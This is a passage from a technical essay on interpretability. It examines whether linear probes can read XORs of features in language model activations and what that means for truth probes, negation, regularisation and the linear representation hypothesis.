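Sparsity and redundancy may contribute. The theorem assumes clean inputs with only a few true at once, while the activations in a shuffled model are probably a mixture of traces from every token. In Newgas's toy model with 100 inputs, training began to produce cruder solutions once ten or more were true at once. A trained model may also store a feature in many places, which Roger's test suggests would help, and shuffling could destroy those copies. The dependence between Marks's training and test sentences may also matter. No published test distinguishes between these possibilities.

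Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, give a sense of how much noise to expect. They calculate how many dimensions a probe needs to read functions such as AND, OR and majority directly from randomly stored features. Their theorems cover only functions that a single threshold can compute, which excludes XOR, and they leave open whether the results hold for learned features. But in their model, k active features in d dimensions add noise of about √(k/d) to a single reading. For 30 active features in 5,120 dimensions this is 0.077, which would lower the accuracy of the XOR probe in the example above from 99.96% to about 90%.

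A trained probe can avoid some of this noise, and features that all the sentences share don't add any. Short, uniform sentences about cities should therefore be easy to probe, as one of Marks's readers suspected. Gao's Amazon reviews vary far more, which might explain the weaker result. Marks's probes also worked on random text, but "true" and "banana" were the last two words of that text, so their signals may have been unusually strong.

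Newgas wrote that there was indirect evidence for such circuits in real language models but "no solid example", and no paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have provided one. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which parts of Llama-3.2-1B produce the signals that linear probes detect. This method could in principle show whether these circuits exist, but the paper applies it only to probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, not to probes for XORs of unrelated features.

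## Does the finding undermine linear probes or the linear representation hypothesis?

Marks's case against linear probes concerns features that never vary in the training data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a feature a, say whether a statement is true, on texts where another feature b, say whether the statement is about geography, is always false. When b is false, a⊕b equals a, so both fit the training labels equally well and the probe learns both. On texts where b is true, a⊕b is the opposite of a, so the part of the probe that learned a⊕b pushes its predictions toward the wrong answer.

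### How much accuracy an XOR can cost

Suppose a and a⊕b have perpendicular directions. An input lies at +s along a's direction if a is true and at −s if a is false. Along the XOR's direction, it lies at +t if a⊕b is true and at −t if a⊕b is false. The training texts then form two clusters, at (s, t) and (−s, −t). With equal noise in all directions, logistic regression learns the direction that joins them, (s, t). The probe's score for an input is s times its first coordinate plus t times its second, and a positive score means "true".

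| a | b | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | (s, t) | s² + t² |
| false | false | (−s, −t) | −(s² + t²) |
| true | true | (s, −t) | s² − t² |
| false | true | (−s, t) | −(s² − t²) |

If the two strengths are equal, every score is zero when b is true, and the probe's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. The strong form of RAX adds XORs of a with larger groups of features. If these are all equally strong too, changing one or more of the constant features reverses half of the probe's learned directions, and accuracy is again 50%. This is why Marks thought RAX implied that probes should fail after even a minor shift in the data.

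Shah replied that a should be more salient than a⊕b. Without noise, a probe trained where b is false stays perfectly accurate when b becomes true, as long as the salience of a (s) is greater than that of a⊕b (t). With noise, the XOR still lowers accuracy. If s is 2, t is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, accuracy falls from about 98.7% in training to 91.0% when b becomes true. A probe that used only a would score 97.7% in both cases.

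Shah also wondered whether a probe might ignore the XOR altogether if a were twice as salient, but doubted that this was the explanation. In this model, the probe still gives the XOR half as much weight as a.

If s is zero, salience can't help, because the score for true inputs is −t² and the probe misclassifies every input. Shah predicted accuracy near 0% for a probe trained after CCS-style normalisation had removed a. The same normalisation also let the banana XOR dominate in the original experiment.

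Small XORs can also add up. If a hundred features are constant in training and then all change at once, each of their XORs with a subtracts t². If each XOR is a tenth as strong as a, together they cancel it completely. So if salience is unequal, probes should get gradually worse as the data change more, which is how Marks described their usual behaviour.

### Why salience is not quite the right measure

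The calculation above assumes equal noise in all directions. But Marks's near-perfect XOR probes imply very little noise along the XOR's direction, and logistic regression gives extra weight to directions with little noise. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that, with unlimited data and equal spread in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction between the two class averages, adjusted for noise in this way.

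In the previous section's example, the XOR has a strength of 0.1 and noise of 0.03. If a has a strength of 1 and noise of 0.3, it is ten times as strong as the XOR but has the same signal-to-noise ratio. A logistic regression probe for a trained on examples where b is false therefore falls to 50% accuracy where b is true. A probe that points from the average example where a is false to the average example where a is true still scores 99.95%, because its weight on the XOR is a tenth of its weight on a.

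So Shah's reply works for probes that rely on salient features, but not always for probes that use every low-noise direction. When Marks and Tegmark test a probe on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, they use the direction from one class's average activation to the other's, which they call a mass-mean probe. Standard regularisation, which penalises large weights, also pushes logistic regression towards that direction.

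### Truth probes and the word "not"

In Marks's post, probes trained to predict the label on "Alice" sentences also worked on "Bob" sentences, but probes trained on statements without negation did much worse on negated ones.

The argument about XORs can account for both results. A truth probe trained on plain statements can't distinguish label from has_not⊕label, the feature that is true when the city really is in the country. There is good reason to expect a model to represent has_not⊕label strongly, so t may well be larger than s. There is no such reason to expect a strong representation of has_alice⊕label.

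A geometric test can check this on other data. It compares the directions of two arrows, one from the average false plain statement to the average true one, and the other between the same averages for negated statements. In the model above, these arrows point along (s, t) and (s, −t), so they are at right angles when the XOR is as strong as the feature itself. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, a mass-mean probe trained on plain statements still tends to rank true negated statements above false ones. At 90 degrees it ranks them at random, and beyond that it ranks them backwards.

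In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases. The directions for city statements and their negations are opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular later, and aligned later still. The directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" are also opposite in this model, but they are aligned in the 70-billion-parameter version. For these comparisons, the XOR of whether the statement is true and whether it says "larger" or "smaller" also has a clear meaning, which is whether the first number is larger.

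Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the pattern for negation with two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a "not". The other, which is the has_not⊕label direction, also separates them, but true and false swap sides when the statements are negated.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. These shares correspond to t² and s², so if the directions are close to perpendicular, the formula predicts reversed answers at layer 7, roughly chance accuracy at layer 12 and successful transfer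 after that.

The measured transfer fits this well. From layer 4 on, probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on other plain statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was about 0. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well to negated statements.

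Larger and newer models tend to do better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, using one layer in each of eight Llama models. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Transfer counted as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5. That is a low bar, but above it the general direction outweighs the reversing one.

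These results support the mechanism Marks described, but not the fear that any unrelated feature will trigger it. Negation, unlike "Alice", changes what a truth probe should output. Poulis and colleagues also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement turned the truth direction by almost 90 degrees in some layers, and that probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy in certain layers. The question is also meaningful, since it plausibly changes what the model computes. Not every failed transfer involves an XOR. Probes trained on simple facts also did poorly on statements that required counting cities in a list, where true and false statements overlapped much more in the activations.

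### Does regularisation protect probes?

Newgas gives a different reason why probes can still work when XORs are readable. In the toy network from the previous section, reading v₁⊕v₂ takes larger weights than reading v₁. According to *Compressed Computation*, typical regularisation should therefore favour v₁ when both fit the training data equally well.

The paper's printed formula for v₁ swaps the neuron classes B1 and B2, so it produces v₂ on the paper's own truth table. The correct formula is 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C. Its weights have the same magnitudes as those in the printed formula, so the comparison with XOR still holds.

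But a regularised probe doesn't have to choose between these two formulas. It takes the smallest weights that fit the training data. If training includes only inputs with v₂ = 0 and the four classes are equally large, that probe is

4A + 4B1 − 2B2 − 2C − 0.2.

In the trained network, about 56% of neurons are in class A, 19% each in B1 and B2, and 6% in C. Larger classes get more of the total weight because spreading a weight over many neurons reduces the penalty. The table compares both probes with exact readings of v₁ and the XOR, and it ignores noise from other inputs.

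| v₁ | v₂ | Exact v₁ | Exact XOR | Probe, equal classes | Probe, actual class sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.35 |

With a threshold of one half, both probes classify v₁ correctly when v₂ becomes 1, so Newgas's conclusion holds. With the actual class sizes it barely holds, because false inputs score 0.48 and a little noise would push many of them over the threshold. The problem is mostly that the scores have shifted upward. True inputs still score 0.87 above false ones, so a new threshold near 0.9 would fix the probe without retraining its weights.

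The kind of regularisation also matters. Regularisation usually penalises the squares of the weights, but *Compressed Computation* notes that penalising their absolute values can reverse the preference in some cases. Even with equal classes, the absolute-value penalty is the same however a probe divides its weight between A and B1. An even split transfers correctly, but a probe that uses only A labels every input with v₂ = 1 "true", and one that uses only B1 always outputs "false".

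### Is this a new kind of failure?

Shah thought such failures were plausible without RAX, citing as an example earlier work on agents in a game called Monster Gridworld. Monsters were almost always present in training, so the agents learned to collect shields, and they kept doing so in tests without monsters.

Marks considered the shield case an ordinary spurious correlation. Shields and high scores went together in training, and he predicted that the agents would stop valuing shields if shields were useless in the training games. An XOR, however, can mislead a probe even if no two basic features are correlated. Marks granted that one could call this a spurious correlation between a and a⊕b. Shah replied that this was exactly the right description and saw no need to distinguish sharply between the two cases.

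Shah is right about the logic, since a⊕b misleads the probe in the same way as any other feature that matches a in training. A researcher can balance the data for a few suspicious features, but Marks still saw no practical way to do this for arbitrary Boolean combinations of them.

That worry is somewhat too pessimistic for XORs. If b is true in half of the examples, independently of a, then a⊕b is uncorrelated with a. If a researcher independently randomises a hundred such features, a is also uncorrelated with its XOR with any group of them, so the work grows with the number of features, not the number of XORs. Marks and Tegmark did this for one feature by training on city statements together with their negations, and their probes transferred better, mainly to other negated statements. Nobody has a complete list of the features a model represents, which is a harder problem because an unlisted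 feature may never vary in the training data.

### Could a successful probe rest on words alone?

XORs can also make a probe look better than it is. In the CCS prompts about movie reviews, the sentiment label is usually right if the review contains "awesome" and the label is "positive", or if neither is true. This rule is the negation of an XOR. If a model linearly represents such combinations, a probe can do well without the model classifying the review's sentiment. Marks suspected this was why CCS worked on models that seemed too small to understand its prompts.

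Tests with untrained networks only partly address this concern. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes couldn't find the answer in the traces of the words that a random network preserves. But training may create readable combinations of words as well as a representation of truth. Marks's test with a shuffled network has the same limitation, because XORs weren't readable there either.

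Transfer to a topic with different words is stronger evidence. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons, some with "larger" and some with "smaller", and these probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. A rule about which number words appear together couldn't classify the Spanish statements that accurately.

### Readable, stored and used

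The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models represent features as directions in their activations. Marks's result doesn't contradict this, since an XOR that a linear probe can read also has a direction. But it weakens a common kind of evidence for the hypothesis, the success of linear probes. If probes can find has_alice⊕has_not, then finding a feature with a probe doesn't show that the model treats that feature as a unit of its own.

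Researchers use "linearly represented" in several senses. In Marks's post, a feature counts as linearly represented if a linear probe can classify it accurately. Hänni and colleagues call a feature *weakly* linearly represented if some linear probe separates the inputs where it is true from those where it is false without error. XORs can also meet the stricter standard used in the Universal-AND problem, which requires a linear probe's output to be within ε of the correct value. If probes for a, b and a∧b all meet that standard, combining their outputs as a + b − 2(a∧b) gives the XOR with an error of less than 4ε.

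None of these definitions describes how the model stores the feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes linear *representation*, which means that the activations are a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value, from linear *accessibility*, which means that linear probes can recover those values. The vector that stores a feature can be almost perpendicular to the probe that reads it, so an accurate probe may not reveal the storage direction.

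Linear accessibility also requires more dimensions. For m features with at most k active at once, nonlinear decoding needs only about k·log(m/k) dimensions, while linear probes need at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k). When k is less than √m, the paper proves a similar lower bound for probes that only have to put true/false features on the correct side of a threshold.

For XORs, even storage is ambiguous. If a model's activations contain vectors for a, b and a⊕b, the same activations can equally be written as a sum of vectors for a, b and a∧b:

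a·v₁ + b·v₂ + (a⊕b)·v₃ = a·(v₁ + v₃) + b·(v₂ + v₃) − 2(a∧b)·v₃.

No probe can decide between these descriptions, because the numbers are identical. Sparsity gives a reason to prefer the one with AND.

### Why XORs fit badly with sparse features

Suppose a model has 1,000 features and 10 of them are active in a given text. Of the 499,500 pairs of features, 45 have both features active, so 45 ANDs are true. An XOR is true when exactly one feature in the pair is active, which happens in 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs. Storing the negated XORs instead would be worse, since 489,600 of those are true.

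The number of dimensions known to be sufficient for superposition grows with the square of k, the number of active features, so going from 45 active features to 9,900 multiplies it by 48,400. This doesn't prove that the XORs can't fit, because the lower bound for true/false features applies only when k is below the square root of the total number of features, about 707 here, and its proof covers features that can vary freely, whereas all these XORs depend on the same 1,000 inputs. But storing each XOR as a separate feature would be a very inefficient use of superposition. The multi-layer networks that Hänni and colleagues construct also require every layer's outputs to be sparse, a condition that ANDs can meet but a full set of XORs can't.

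XORs can be read without such storage if the ANDs are available. Sparsity also makes XORs easy to read for a less interesting reason. OR and XOR differ only when both features are active, which is true of 45 of the 499,500 pairs on such texts, so a probe for OR would agree with XOR about 99.99% of the time, averaged over all pairs. High accuracy on ordinary text is therefore almost no evidence for RAX, and a real test needs balanced data like Marks's.

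Reading a feature with a probe doesn't show that the model *uses* it. Researchers can study whether it does by changing the activations and watching the output. Marks and Tegmark moved activations along truth directions to make LLaMA-2 models treat false statements about Spanish words as true. A score of 0 meant no change, and a score of 1 meant the model was as confident as it was in a true statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that logistic regression found from statements about cities scored 0.13, while the mass-mean direction from the same data scored 0.77, even though the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

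Hänni and colleagues suspect that models may never use XORs like Marks's. They are also cautious about sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions that researchers often interpret as the model's features. Marks reports no intervention on the has_alice⊕has_not direction, so his post does not show whether anything in LLaMA-2-13B depends on it.
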